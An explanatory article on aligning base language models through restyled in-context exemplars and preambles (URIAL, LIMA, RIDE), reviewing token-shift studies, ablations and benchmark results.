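# Restyling example answers to align base language models: openers, structure, length and disclaimers

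## Base models and why the style of examples matters

Restyling is a way to make a base model, which has been trained only to predict text, behave like an assistant without further training. The prompt writer rewrites a few example answers in the style of a chat assistant, with a friendly opening, a numbered list, and a closing summary or safety reminder, then places them with their questions before the user's question. The method's appeal rests on the disputed claim that a base model already has most of the knowledge an assistant needs and mainly lacks the style.

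A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce an answer, a program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model on a very large body of ordinary text. This stage is called pretraining, and the resulting model is the base model.

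Pretraining does not teach a model to treat a question as a request. In ordinary text, a question may open an exam paper or a forum thread, or appear in a list of similar questions, and a base model may continue the text in any of those ways. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, describe four resulting faults. The model repeats the question, invents more questions, adds context around the question, or gives a barely coherent or unhelpful answer.

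Developers usually remove these faults with two more rounds of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model on instructions paired with good answers, written by people or by another model, which makes similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they build a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Lin and colleagues call the two rounds together "alignment tuning". In this literature, "aligned" means little more than "tuned to follow instructions helpfully and safely", a narrower meaning than in debates about AI risk.

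A prompt can achieve some of the same effects. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it starts writing, and an exemplar is a question and answer included there for the model to imitate. Researchers call this imitation in-context learning. It leaves the model's weights, the numbers set by training, unchanged. Lin and colleagues found that a base model consistently answers questions even when given only a template that marks where the question ends and the answer begins. Improving the quality of the answers is harder. If the exemplars are plain, such as one that answers a question about renewable energy with "Solar energy, wind energy, …", the model writes plain answers too, and the researchers observed that people often dislike these even when they contain no factual errors. To improve the answers, they created URIAL, a fixed prompt with a short preamble and three restyled exemplars.

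### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea behind URIAL appeared some months earlier. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, while "alignment teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. The paper called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. If the hypothesis holds, a small set of examples should be enough to tune a model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning.

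Of the examples, 750 came from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote or selected the other 250 by hand. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 test prompts with those of other systems. They judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. The model also beat a version tuned on 52,000 examples using other researchers' recipe.

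Zhou and colleagues kept a uniform tone in the answers they wrote themselves, often acknowledging the question before answering it. Their preliminary experiments suggested that this consistency generally improved the model, and they guessed that the acknowledgement helps the model lay out its reasoning. Still, the preference results support the hypothesis only indirectly. Raters respond to style and substance at once, so the 43% figure doesn't show which of the two came from the 1,000 examples.

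### The token-shift study

Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence inside the answers. They had a tuned model answer each question by greedy decoding, which means always taking the most probable token. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer up to that point, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's next token. They called this rank η and grouped the positions by it. The table gives their averages over 1,000 questions for Llama-2-7B, a base model from Meta, and its tuned version, Llama-2-7B-chat. The last two shares follow by subtraction from the 77.7% they reported for the top rank and the 92.2% for the top three.

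| Position | Rank of the tuned model's token in the base model | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | η = 1 | 77.7% |
| Marginal | 1 < η ≤ 3 | 14.5% |
| Shifted | η > 3 | 7.8% |

An answer about who created Superman contains an example of a marginal position. After "two American comic book", the tuned model gave "artists" 48% and "writers" 45%, while the base model put "writers" first at 58% and "artists" third at 13%. This difference matters little to the answer. In another answer, the key word, "Chihuahua", and the animal's weight and length fell mostly on unshifted positions, so the base model would have produced these facts on its own once the sentence had started.

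The researchers repeated the count on two more pairs of models, Llama-2 with Vicuna and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct, both tuned by SFT alone. Shifted tokens made up 5 to 7% of positions across the three pairs. (Their conclusion widens this to 5 to 8%, which fits the 7.8% above better.) The same words kept turning up among them:

- greetings and acknowledgements at the start, such as "Hello", "Thank", "Of course" and "Great question";
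- words that set up a list, such as "Here are some", "including" and the numeral "1";
- words of caution or refusal, such as "However", "sorry", "cannot" and the beginning of "apologize";
- "Remember", which leads into a closing reminder, and phrases that invite another question.

The gap between the models also shrinks as the answer goes on. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, decreases, and the probability that the base model gives to the tuned model's token rises close to 1 by the end. That token's average rank is already below 5 soon after the fifth position. Much of the difference between the models is therefore in the opening, which also matters for safety because a refusal is usually clear from its first words.

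The tokens that a base model lacks are largely generic, so three well-chosen example answers can display them. Lin and colleagues found that a base model given only the opening "Thank you for asking! The" went on to write a fluent and correct answer. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a study of output diversity, Yang (2026) similarly reports that tuned models produce a narrow range of outputs and that a few stylistic tokens are enough to steer a base model into that range.

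### What a count of tokens leaves out

The 77.7% figure is easy to over-read, partly because of the method. The base model never wrote a whole answer. It saw only the question when it ranked candidates for the first token, but at every later position it was continuing text that the tuned model had written. The study therefore mostly measured how well a base model continues in an assistant's voice, which is a weaker test than having it answer alone. The two models also received different templates, a bare question-and-answer layout for the base model and the official format for the tuned one, with a long instruction to be helpful, respectful and honest. Some of the shift may therefore come from the prompt rather than the tuning.

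The categories also understate how much the base and tuned models differ, because a base model under greedy decoding would still produce a different token at a marginal position. In a 250-token answer, the Llama-2-7B shares imply about 20 shifted positions and 36 marginal ones, so the base model would choose a different token from the tuned model at about 56 positions.

A much more serious problem is that the count gives every token the same weight, even though a single token can determine the rest of the answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) examined this in GPT-3.5 on seven tasks. They took one answer, swapped in each probable alternative at each position, and had the model finish the text many times from there. In many answers they found "forking tokens", where the distribution of final answers changed abruptly. For one question about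 an actress, the correct name was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, when the distribution collapsed onto a wrong name. Some forking tokens were content words, as one would expect, but others were punctuation marks or spaces.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three smaller examples from school maths problems. In one, a small Llama model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left out the host of the birthday party. When the researchers reduced the model's general tendency towards frequent tokens, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma and got the sum right. They present these cases as illustrations and don't claim to have proved causation.

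So a stylistic token may well affect the substance of an answer. Opening with "To find the total cost, we need" can lead the model to work through steps it would skip if it gave only a number. This helps the hypothesis by explaining how restyled examples might improve correctness, but it also weakens the case for it, because a low percentage of shifted tokens doesn't show that tuning changed little.

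### Later tests of the hypothesis

Later work has repeated the count and found that reinforcement learning shifts even fewer tokens than SFT. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the method of Lin and colleagues to models trained for reasoning and maths. After SFT, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% shifted, close to the 2023 figures. After GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, 95.1% were unshifted and 0.2% shifted. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) also found that token ranks changed far less after reinforcement learning than after SFT. The few tokens that did change rank after reinforcement learning tended to be logical or task-related words.

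*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, examines how much those few tokens matter. The team compared a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One of these showed almost no divergence from the base model at more than 98% of positions. The team then had the base model solve problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and at points of high divergence replaced its token with the one the trained model would have chosen. Replacing fewer than 4% of tokens, about 38 per solution, raised accuracy from about 8% to about 25%, the trained model's level. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each of the trained model's solutions lowered accuracy to 8%. The team notes that most of these tokens looked reasonable to a human reader.

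This result only partly supports the superficial alignment hypothesis. Where the two models diverged, the trained model's preferred token was already among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time, so the better solution was within the base model's reach. But choosing it was not a matter of format, which counts against the hypothesis. The experiment concerns training for mathematical reasoning, which differs from chat tuning, and the swaps relied on the trained model to supply the right token, which an exemplar cannot do for a problem it doesn't cover.

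A more direct attempt to separate style from substance comes from Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They froze the whole base model except its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities, and trained an addition to that layer to imitate the chat model. A change there can alter which token comes out, but it leaves untouched how the model combines information from earlier text. Whatever the last layer could learn they counted as superficial. They also ran the URIAL prompt and a fine-tune in the manner of LIMA. For Llama-2-7B they got:

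| Version | School maths, correct | Truthful and informative answers | Toxicity (lower is better) | Harm score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 0.77 | 3.84 |
| Base model with URIAL | 4.9% | 41% | 0.00 | 1.29 |
| Base model with LIMA tuning | 5.8% | 42% | 0.86 | 4.63 |
| Base model with new last layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Chat model | 23.0% | 68% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

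Style accounts for all of the improvement in safety and toxicity on these tests, but for much less of the improvement in maths. Averaged over the 7B and 13B models, the new last layer recovered 58% of the chat model's gain in maths and 78% of its gain in truthfulness. In a problem about a bakery bill, the base model with the new layer set out its working in the same orderly steps as the chat model, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat model correctly wrote 694, and its 6 was a shifted token because the base model would have put an 8 there. Counting shifted tokens does not distinguish that digit from a stylistic token such as "Hello".

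In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue that superficial knowledge need not sit in the last layer. They propose measuring information instead, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance on a task when it can use the model's weights. The program could be a prompt, a set of training examples or a file of weight changes. On this reading, the hypothesis claims that pretrained models make short programs sufficient for many hard tasks.

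Their results partly support that version. A program of 4,358 bits, about 550 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on school maths, where the unaided base models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The shortest programs were prompts, including some modelled on URIAL, and they brought what the researchers call modest gains. Larger gains required training data or weight changes. The small base model SmolLM3 needed a program of roughly six gigabytes to reach its best maths score. After full tuning, programs longer than 10,000 bits added almost nothing. Earlier critics had objected that performance keeps improving well beyond a handful of examples, and these curves support that objection without refuting the weaker claim. The lengths are upper bounds, since a shorter program may always exist. The full tuning of these models had also included the training data for both the maths and the instruction-following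 benchmarks, which may explain part of its effect.

On this evidence, a restyled prompt should help most with tone, structure and refusals, and least when an answer depends on a calculation or on a fact that the base model ranks low.

### The benchmarks that recur

Most experiments on restyling rely on an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' answers. Such judges may reward length and formatting in themselves, and restyling changes both. Three sets of questions come up repeatedly.

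- **just-eval-instruct**, from Lin and colleagues, has 1,000 instructions: GPT-4 scores 800 ordinary ones from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scores 200 malicious ones from 1 to 5 on safety.
- **MT-Bench** puts a question and then a follow-up, and the judge marks the answers in each of the two turns from 1 to 10.
- **AlpacaEval** reports a win rate, the share of its 805 instructions on which the judge prefers the tested model's answer to a reference model's.

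## Rewriting an exemplar answer step by step

To restyle an example answer, the prompt writer starts with a correct answer and rewrites it in the style of an assistant. Lin and colleagues demonstrate this with a question about common types of renewable energy. The plain answer is nine words: "Solar energy, wind energy, hydropower, geothermal energy, biomass energy." The URIAL version names the same five sources in the same order but is about 250 words long.

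### From nine words to 250

The rewriting breaks down into five steps.

1. Add an opener that accepts the question and turns it into a statement. The URIAL answer begins "Hello! Absolutely, below are some of the most common types", and the sentence ends in a colon, so a list has to follow.
2. Give each item its own numbered line and a short label, so that "Solar energy, wind energy" becomes "1. Solar Energy:" and "2. Wind Energy:". The reader can now scan the answer, and each number leads the model on to the next item.
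3. Explain each item in two or three sentences after its label. The geothermal item, for instance, covers where the heat comes from and what people use it for. These explanations make up about four-fifths of the finished answer.
4. Close with a summary. URIAL's is a single sentence, to the effect that each source has advantages and challenges but together they offer the best hope of sustainable energy use. It rounds the answer off and adds almost no information.
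5. Invite the user to continue, as in "Please let me know if you have any other questions!" This keeps the tone conversational, and probably also gives the base model a recognisable place to stop.

Lin and colleagues use the format "[n]. [topic]: [details]" for the second and third steps to draw information out of base models efficiently. This choice follows from their token-shift study, in which the base model usually ranked the factual words first once a sentence was under way. After "3. Hydropower:", for example, the most likely continuation is a fact about hydropower. They had also noticed that ChatGPT and similar models list things very often, presumably because human raters had rewarded lists during training. So the format may help by bringing out knowledge or simply by matching what raters like, and we can't determine which from a better score for the whole prompt.

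The rewriting keeps the five names but adds explanations, and some of the new claims are shaky. According to the solar item, panels make electricity "without any moving parts, noise, pollution, or damage to the environment", which ignores the effects of manufacturing them. The hydropower item includes tidal and wave energy, which are often counted separately. A plain exemplar and its URIAL version therefore differ in length and information as well as tone.

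### The three default exemplars

The renewable-energy answer comes last in the default URIAL prompt. A preamble and two other exemplars come before it.

| Question | Opening | Main part | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best way to torture a friend who stole money | Sympathy, then a refusal | Advice to talk to someone trusted, or to report a crime; no list | Reminder that violence solves nothing; "I hope it helps!" |
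| How a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights | Greeting and a statement of the legal limits | Six numbered techniques | Reminder that coercion is illegal; offer of more help |
| Common types of renewable energy | Greeting and agreement | Five numbered sources | Summary; invitation to ask more |

Lin and colleagues included the torture question to demonstrate refusal. A plain exemplar would have answered "Sorry, I cannot answer this." Their fuller answer comforts the user, declines, gives the ethical reason and suggests what to do instead.

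They describe the detective question as a mix of role-play and advice. It also comes close to a harmful topic, putting pressure on a person, but it has a legitimate answer. Alongside the torture question, it probably helps the base model treat an uncomfortable subject as answerable within limits. It is less useful as an exemplar of role-play, because the user casts the assistant as the detective but the answer advises a detective instead of speaking as one. A writer who wants the model to stay in character would need an exemplar that does so.

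The renewable-energy question is an ordinary request for information, and Lin and colleagues kept it when they cut the prompt to a single exemplar.

The refusal has no list, so the three example answers together don't show the model only one layout. When Lin and colleagues gave the base model Mistral-7B the URIAL prompt and asked whether Facebook had changed its name, it correctly answered yes in two unnumbered paragraphs.

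In the project's code repository, AI2, the research institute where Lin and colleagues worked, now recommends two newer prompts instead of the default. Each has three exemplars and about 1,000 tokens. AI2 describes one as "safer" and the other as "no refusal".

### How many exemplars, and what they cost

The URIAL prompt takes 543 tokens with one exemplar, 1,011 with three and 2,026 with eight. AI2 says the preamble alone takes about 150 tokens, so the renewable-energy exemplar accounts for nearly 400. The eight-exemplar version adds five more, on mathematics, coding, poetry, a procedure and safety, at about 200 tokens each.

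Lin and colleagues recommend three exemplars. Using eight made Llama-2-7B safer but lowered its scores on every other aspect, and it barely changed Mistral-7B's average on their 5-point benchmark, from 4.63 to 4.62. Larger models may need fewer exemplars, since Llama-2-70B scored 4.62 with only the renewable-energy exemplar, against 4.74 with all three.

The choice of questions seems to matter little if the answers share the same style. Lin and colleagues wrote a second set of three exemplars and tried it on Mistral-7B, which scored 4.64, against 4.63 with the default set. Its answers averaged about 186 words with either set. This was one alternative set on one model, and the same people wrote both sets, so the result doesn't show that any three questions would work. The style also isn't always enough to match a tuned model. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in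 LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) found that URIAL still trailed instruction fine-tuning on MT-Bench, especially with more capable base models.

A server needs to process URIAL's 1,000-token prompt only once, rather than for every question. As a language model processes a prompt, it computes two sets of numbers for each token, called keys and values, and uses them to compute later tokens. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the text before it. The URIAL preamble and exemplars come first and never change, so their keys and values are the same for every user. The server can store them in a KV cache and load them for each new question.

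For this to work, the writer has to put the fixed text before anything that varies, such as the date or the user's name, because a one-word change near the start forces the server to recompute everything after it. Retrieval, a baseline method in which a program looks up exemplars similar to each new question, has the same problem. AI2 notes on its project page that the server cannot cache the prompt in advance because it is different every time.

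Caching the exemplars saves time, but they still occupy part of the context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at once. Lin and colleagues consider 1,000 tokens harmless now that windows have grown, which is fair for most recent models but was not true of OLMo-7B, an open base model with a window of 2,048 tokens. The eight-exemplar URIAL prompt would leave it 22 tokens for both the question and the answer.

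### Letting a language model do the rewriting

Handwritten exemplars depend on the writer's judgement, and it is hard to tell which choices mattered. In *RIDE*, Hua, Qu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite the exemplars instead, so that they could apply the same change of style to many of them and measure the result.

They took ordinary questions with answers from UltraChat, a large collection of conversations, and unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse. They ranked these candidates by value impact, which is the average change in a base model's score on 50 validation questions when the candidate is added to the prompt. An LLM judge scored the answers. They kept the top 20 candidates from each source.

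The prompt that they gave GPT-4o has three parts:

1. The instruction describes the style. For the fullest style, GPT-4o has to announce what it will list, list it in detail, and finish with a summary and further explanation. The answers should be long, with a human tone "if appropriate".
2. A worked example shows the result. It is an answer about deep-frying a turkey, with a friendly opener, seven labelled steps and a closing reminder about safety.
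3. The question and answer to be rewritten come last.

The worked example contains only the finished answer, so GPT-4o has no plain version to compare it with. The example also ends with a safety reminder that the instruction doesn't mention, and GPT-4o could easily treat this as part of the style. A writer who borrows the method but wants no disclaimers should choose a worked example without one.

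Hua and colleagues compared five styles with the unchanged answers:

- three-part, with an introduction, a numbered explanation and a summary;
- lengthy, which adds detail while keeping the meaning;
- human, with a conversational or first-person tone;
- combined, which applies the three styles above together;
- refusal, which declines, gives the reason and then offers safe guidance.

On their measurements, the combined style suited the ordinary questions best, and the refusal style suited the unsafe requests.

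The refusal style has its own prompt, in which GPT-4o first judges whether the question is unsafe. If it is, GPT-4o refuses with a reason and then gives advice that could still help the user. The worked example is a request for flyers to frighten voters away from an election. SORRY-Bench supplies requests without reference answers, so GPT-4o wrote these exemplar answers from scratch rather than restyling existing ones.

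### Searching for a good set of three

The three best individual exemplars may not make the best set, because they can repeat one another or pull the style in different directions. Trying every set would be slow. Hua and colleagues put the 20 factual candidates in the combined style and the 20 unsafe ones in both the combined and the refusal styles. That makes 60 candidates and 34,220 possible sets of three, and scoring one set takes 50 answers from the base model and 50 judgements. They searched a small part of this space:

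1. Rank all the candidates by average value impact and take the top ones as the starting set.
2. Replace one member of the set with the best candidate outside it, then measure the new set's value impact.
3. Put the new set in a queue, so that the program can try further replacements on it later.
4. If several replacements in a row lower the score, stop trying weaker candidates in that place.
5. When the queue is empty, keep the set with the highest score.

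The fourth step relies on their observation that exemplars which do well alone tend to do well in combination. It can miss a weak exemplar that complements two strong ones, and they claim only an approximately locally optimal result. They give the size of the starting set as 20, but swapping one exemplar for another can't reduce that to three, so anyone repeating the search would have to start with three.

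The search produced three sets of example answers, all with URIAL's preamble. The first contains answers about making coffee in a French press, the environmental effects of mining in Central and South America, and the taste of durian. The other two replace the durian answer with a response to a request for eight insulting comments about a classmate. That response is rewritten in the combined style in one set and in the refusal style in the other.

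To measure how much the ranking contributed, Hua and colleagues drew 20 candidates at random from each source, restyled them and ran the same search, repeating this five times. The randomly drawn sets had an average value impact of 1.21 to 1.43, depending on the mix of exemplars, compared with 1.32 to 1.53 for the ranked sets. Random selection therefore kept more than 90% of the gain. The ranked sets may have scored slightly too high, because they used the same 50 questions to rank the candidates and to score the finished sets.

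Hua and colleagues also credit the search with RIDE's large lead over a simple prompt made of their top-ranked exemplars. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the simple prompt apparently used the exemplars before restyling, so the lead could come from either the restyling or the search.

For someone writing a single prompt, I'd draw a modest conclusion.

 

Careful restyling of a few sensible questions probably matters more than an elaborate search, which fits the near-identical scores of URIAL's two handwritten sets.

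### Checking the rewritten answer

The first thing to check is whether the rewrite kept the facts. Hua and colleagues warn that a language model may invent things when it alters content, and their analysis assumes that only style varies. But the exemplars they print show that the content changed too. The rewritten coffee answer adds a figure of around 200°F (93°C) to "just below boiling point", which is harmless and even useful. The original durian answer compared the taste to blue cheese, nuts and onions. The rewritten one adds almond, vanilla, caramel, garlic and a possible metallic finish, and drops the admission "I don't have personal experiences".

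The mining answer changed more subtly, in that its claims became stronger. In the original, environmental assessments help identify problems, but in the rewrite they are critical to "ensuring that mining activities do not cause irreparable harm". This is easy to miss on a quick read, so the writer should compare the two versions sentence by sentence.

It is unclear how much such errors hurt the base model's other answers. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research that found exemplars mainly convey style and format, and that their truth matters less. If so, a doubtful claim about durian shouldn't make answers about tax law worse. But a user who asks about something close to an exemplar may get the same error in the answer, and exemplars full of unsupported detail may lead the model to produce more of it.

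The layout needs checking too. In the mining answer, the fifth item lost its label when "Technology:" became "Technology is playing a significant role", while the other six items kept theirs. A base model copies patterns, so the writer should restore the missing label.

A numbered list suits steps for making coffee but not a description of how durian tastes. The rewritten durian answer has five numbered headings and doesn't describe the flavour until the third. The list worked even less well for the request for insults. In the combined style, GPT-4o refused to write the eight insults, then gave eight numbered tips for behaving well online. The refusal style produced one short paragraph, which suits the request much better.

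Lists in the exemplars can also lead the base model to pad its own. Lin and colleagues show an answer in which Llama-2-70B, using URIAL, suggests ten twists for a murder mystery. The last five follow one template, in which the killer turns out to be someone previously considered a victim, a witness, a suspect and so on. GPT-4, as judge, gave the answer 5 out of 5 for depth and praised its "10 unique ideas". Because an LLM judge can miss this kind of padding, a writer also has to read some of the model's answers.

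Finally, each answer's length should suit its question. Rewriting lengthened the coffee answer from about 215 words to about 370, and the durian answer from about 100 to about 340. Together, the two rewritten answers are longer than the entire 671-word URIAL prompt. RIDE's prompts were too long for OLMo-7B's context window, so Hua and colleagues deleted list items at random to make them fit. Long exemplars also lead to long answers. On Lin and colleagues' benchmark, Mistral-7B averaged 305 words per answer with RIDE's three factual exemplars and 215 with URIAL's. Neither set includes a question that needs only a one-line answer. If users are likely to ask such questions, the writer should add one and keep its answer short.

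## Writing the preamble that describes the assistant

A base model only continues the text it is given, so the preamble of a URIAL-style prompt, though it reads like a list of instructions, works by changing what kind of text that is. If a document opens by introducing a series of conversations with a helpful, honest AI assistant, the most likely continuation after a question is the kind of answer such an assistant would give.

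Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, expressed this in terms of probability. A language model assigns any text X a probability, P(X). Putting a prompt C before the text changes this to P(X|C), the probability of X given C. Fine-tuning on C changes P(X) itself, making text like C more probable in general. They illustrated the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model prompted with the list predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new text, though it soon continues the sequence if the text begins to count. A preamble resembles the prompted list because it adds no knowledge of assistants and only makes it likely that an assistant speaks next.

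Later researchers have described the same idea in terms of characters. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) outlines a "simulator" view, in which the base model predicts text and has no values of its own, and the assistant is one character that people can prompt or train it to play. *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises a related account by Marks and colleagues, the persona selection model, in which a model learns in pretraining to simulate many people, fictional characters and AIs, and developers then train it further to select and refine one of them, the assistant. A preamble is meant to select the assistant without refining it.

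### From fourteen conversations to one paragraph

Askell and colleagues at Anthropic wanted an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless ("HHH"). Their prompt was about 4,600 words long and consisted of 14 fictional conversations in which the assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it without much planning, before the team had built any tests.

None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, but the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. The researchers attributed this to the "personality" that the prompt gave the models. They tested the idea with about 50 questions on harm, each with a better and a worse response to choose between. The prompt raised the models' scores, and larger models did better. The test was rough because the researchers wrote the questions themselves,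 but it suggests that a model prompted to act as a polite and careful character will also refuse some of the things that character would likely refuse.

On two sets of coding problems, the long prompt lowered the scores of the smaller models and raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Crowd workers seemed to like the models less when the prompt was shorter and contained only one conversation.

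The prompt took up a large part of the context window, so Askell and colleagues tried to build its effect into the weights. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to predict, without the prompt, what the original predicted with it. In symbols, they minimised

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X) ),

where p₀ is the original model, p_θ is the copy, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions. They called this context distillation. It matched the prompt on many tests, though people who chatted with both versions preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time.

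They also warned that a prompted model may only imitate an honest manner. For example, it might imply that it can book a flight because a helpful person in its training text could have done so. URIAL has the same weakness, since its preamble describes the assistant as honest but doesn't specify what the assistant can and can't do.

Lin and colleagues cut the whole prompt to 671 words and moved much of the assistant's character from the example conversations into a single descriptive paragraph. They adapted it from the paragraph Meta suggested for Llama-2-chat. This was somewhat experimental, because Llama-2-chat is a tuned model and few researchers had tried such text on a base model.

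### The parts of URIAL's preamble

| Part | URIAL's wording, in brief | Likely effect on a base model |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | A list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant follows | Identifies the kind of document |
| Format | Queries are under one heading and responses under another | Ties each heading to a speaker |
| Character | Helpful, respectful and honest; as helpful as possible while ensuring safety | Makes considerate answers more probable |
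| Manner | Well structured, detailed and engaging | Matches the restyled exemplars |
| Limits | No fake, harmful, toxic or illegal content, even if it might be helpful | Makes harmful answers less probable |
| Permission to decline | The assistant can reject some controversial topics | Makes refusal a normal kind of answer |

The preamble calls the assistant "you", as prompts for tuned models do. In a document that a base model is continuing, "you" could refer to anyone, including the human in the conversations. URIAL's first sentence makes the meaning clear by introducing "an AI assistant (you)". A writer who cuts this introduction to save space should rewrite the later sentences in the third person. Any headings named in the preamble should match those in the exemplars.

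Lin and colleagues added the sentence on manner and the permission to decline to the Llama-2 preamble. They dropped its instructions to explain when a question makes no sense and to avoid giving false information when the assistant doesn't know the answer. All that remains of these is URIAL's ban on "fake" content. None of URIAL's three default exemplars shows the assistant admitting ignorance either, so little in the prompt makes "I don't know" a likely answer. If the assistant will field factual questions, the writer could restore the instruction on false information and should probably add an exemplar that follows it.

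### Removing the parts one at a time

In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how much the preamble contributes. They divided the URIAL prompt into format marks (the Markdown symbols that set off each question and answer), the preamble and the exemplars. They tested all eight combinations of these parts on the Llama-2 base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, running the largest in a compressed form. Each model answered 100 ordinary and 100 malicious instructions from just-eval-instruct, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the average score over six aspects, including safety.

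| Prompt contents besides the user's question | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.91 | 2.05 | 2.12 |
| Format marks | 2.60 | 2.83 | 2.98 |
| Preamble | 3.10 | 3.56 | 1.74 |
| Format marks and preamble | 3.25 | 3.55 | 3.81 |
| Exemplars | 4.28 | 4.43 | 4.73 |
| Format marks and exemplars | 4.30 | 4.48 | 4.79 |
| Preamble and exemplars | 4.34 | 4.49 | 4.77 |
| All three | 4.19 | 4.46 | 4.83 |

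The exemplars matter most. At every model size, prompts with them scored at least 4.19 and prompts without them scored at most 3.81.

Huang and colleagues rank the preamble above the format marks, but their test slightly favours the preamble. When a prompt had a preamble or exemplars, they removed only the symbols from the marks and left the words "Query:" and "Answer:", so the "preamble" row measures the combined effect of the preamble and these labels. A fairer measure of the preamble's own effect is the difference between the second and fourth rows, which is 0.65 at 7B, 0.72 at 13B and 0.83 at 70B.

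The 70B model averaged 2.98 with the format marks alone, 3.81 with the preamble added, and 4.83 with the exemplars as well. More than half of the preamble's gain came from safety, which rose from 1.74 to 4.43. Depth rose only from 2.09 to 2.66, and the answers still averaged 94 words, despite the request for detailed information in the preamble. With the exemplars added, the answers grew to 175 words and depth reached 4.33. For this model at least, a sentence in the preamble was enough to prevent most harmful answers, but detailed answers required examples.

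The largest model got the lowest score in the table, 1.74, when its prompt had a preamble but no format marks or exemplars. In 161 of its 200 answers, it wrote "Query:" again instead of responding. The researchers' program cuts off an answer where a new question starts, so these answers were empty. The preamble may have caused this, because it introduces a list of conversations, and a list can continue with another query. That doesn't explain why the 7B and 13B models handled the same prompt normally, and Huang and colleagues say only that the method is somewhat unstable. The fault disappeared when they added either the format marks or the exemplars. A preamble should therefore always come with one or the other, and counting empty answers helps show whether an average can be trusted.

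### What the preamble adds once exemplars are present

Most people who write a preamble will use it with exemplars, where its effect is much smaller. The table compares prompts that have format marks and exemplars, first without the preamble and then with it.

| Model | Helpfulness | Average of the five ordinary aspects | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.29 → 4.05 | 4.21 → 4.04 | 4.75 → 4.97 |
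| 13B | 4.45 → 4.41 | 4.41 → 4.36 | 4.81 → 4.95 |
| 70B | 4.88 → 4.93 | 4.75 → 4.79 | 4.97 → 5.00 |

I calculated the middle column from the separate scores in the study. At 7B, the preamble made the model safer but less helpful, and its overall average fell. Huang and colleagues found a slight trade-off of the same kind at 13B and none at 70B. They conclude that the trade-off shrinks as models grow. This is plausible, but the 70B model already scored 4.97 for safety without the preamble, so the preamble could hardly raise that score.

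The differences are also small for a test of this size. With 100 malicious instructions, five or six answers moving from the lowest score to the highest would produce the 7B model's safety gain of 0.22. The study gives no margins of error and notes that using only part of the test set may have made the results noisier. Without the format marks, the safety gain at 7B was larger, from 4.17 to 5.00, and so is less likely to be chance.

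The preamble's exact wording seems to matter less than having one. Huang and colleagues replaced URIAL's preamble with the Llama-2 text and kept everything else the same. The average changed by at most 0.08 at any size, whereas replacing the exemplar answers with GPT-4's changed it by up to 0.47. But both preambles describe a helpful, safe assistant, so this comparison provides little evidence about preambles with a different character.

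A preamble can lower the scores of a model that doesn't need it. Huang and colleagues also ran the Llama-2-chat models with and without the preamble that Meta wrote for them. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the preamble lowered the 70B chat model's score from 29.4% to 18.0% and the 7B model's from 18.6% to 10.2%. An answer counts as correct only if the right fact appears in its first sentence, so a more cautious or polite opening could explain some of the drop. On MT-Bench, which has no such rule, the 70B chat model still dropped from 6.31 to 5.91. Zhao and colleagues found a smaller effect when they gave URIAL's rules to a tuned Mistral model, whose score went from 7.55 to 7.48, a change within the variation between runs.

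### Rules against examples

Zhao and colleagues also tested the rules on a base model, Mistral-7B-v0.2. They tried every subset of the three URIAL exemplars, including none, with and without the rules, and scored the answers on MT-Bench. More exemplars raised the score for the first question in each conversation. The rules did not significantly change the scores for the first or second answers.

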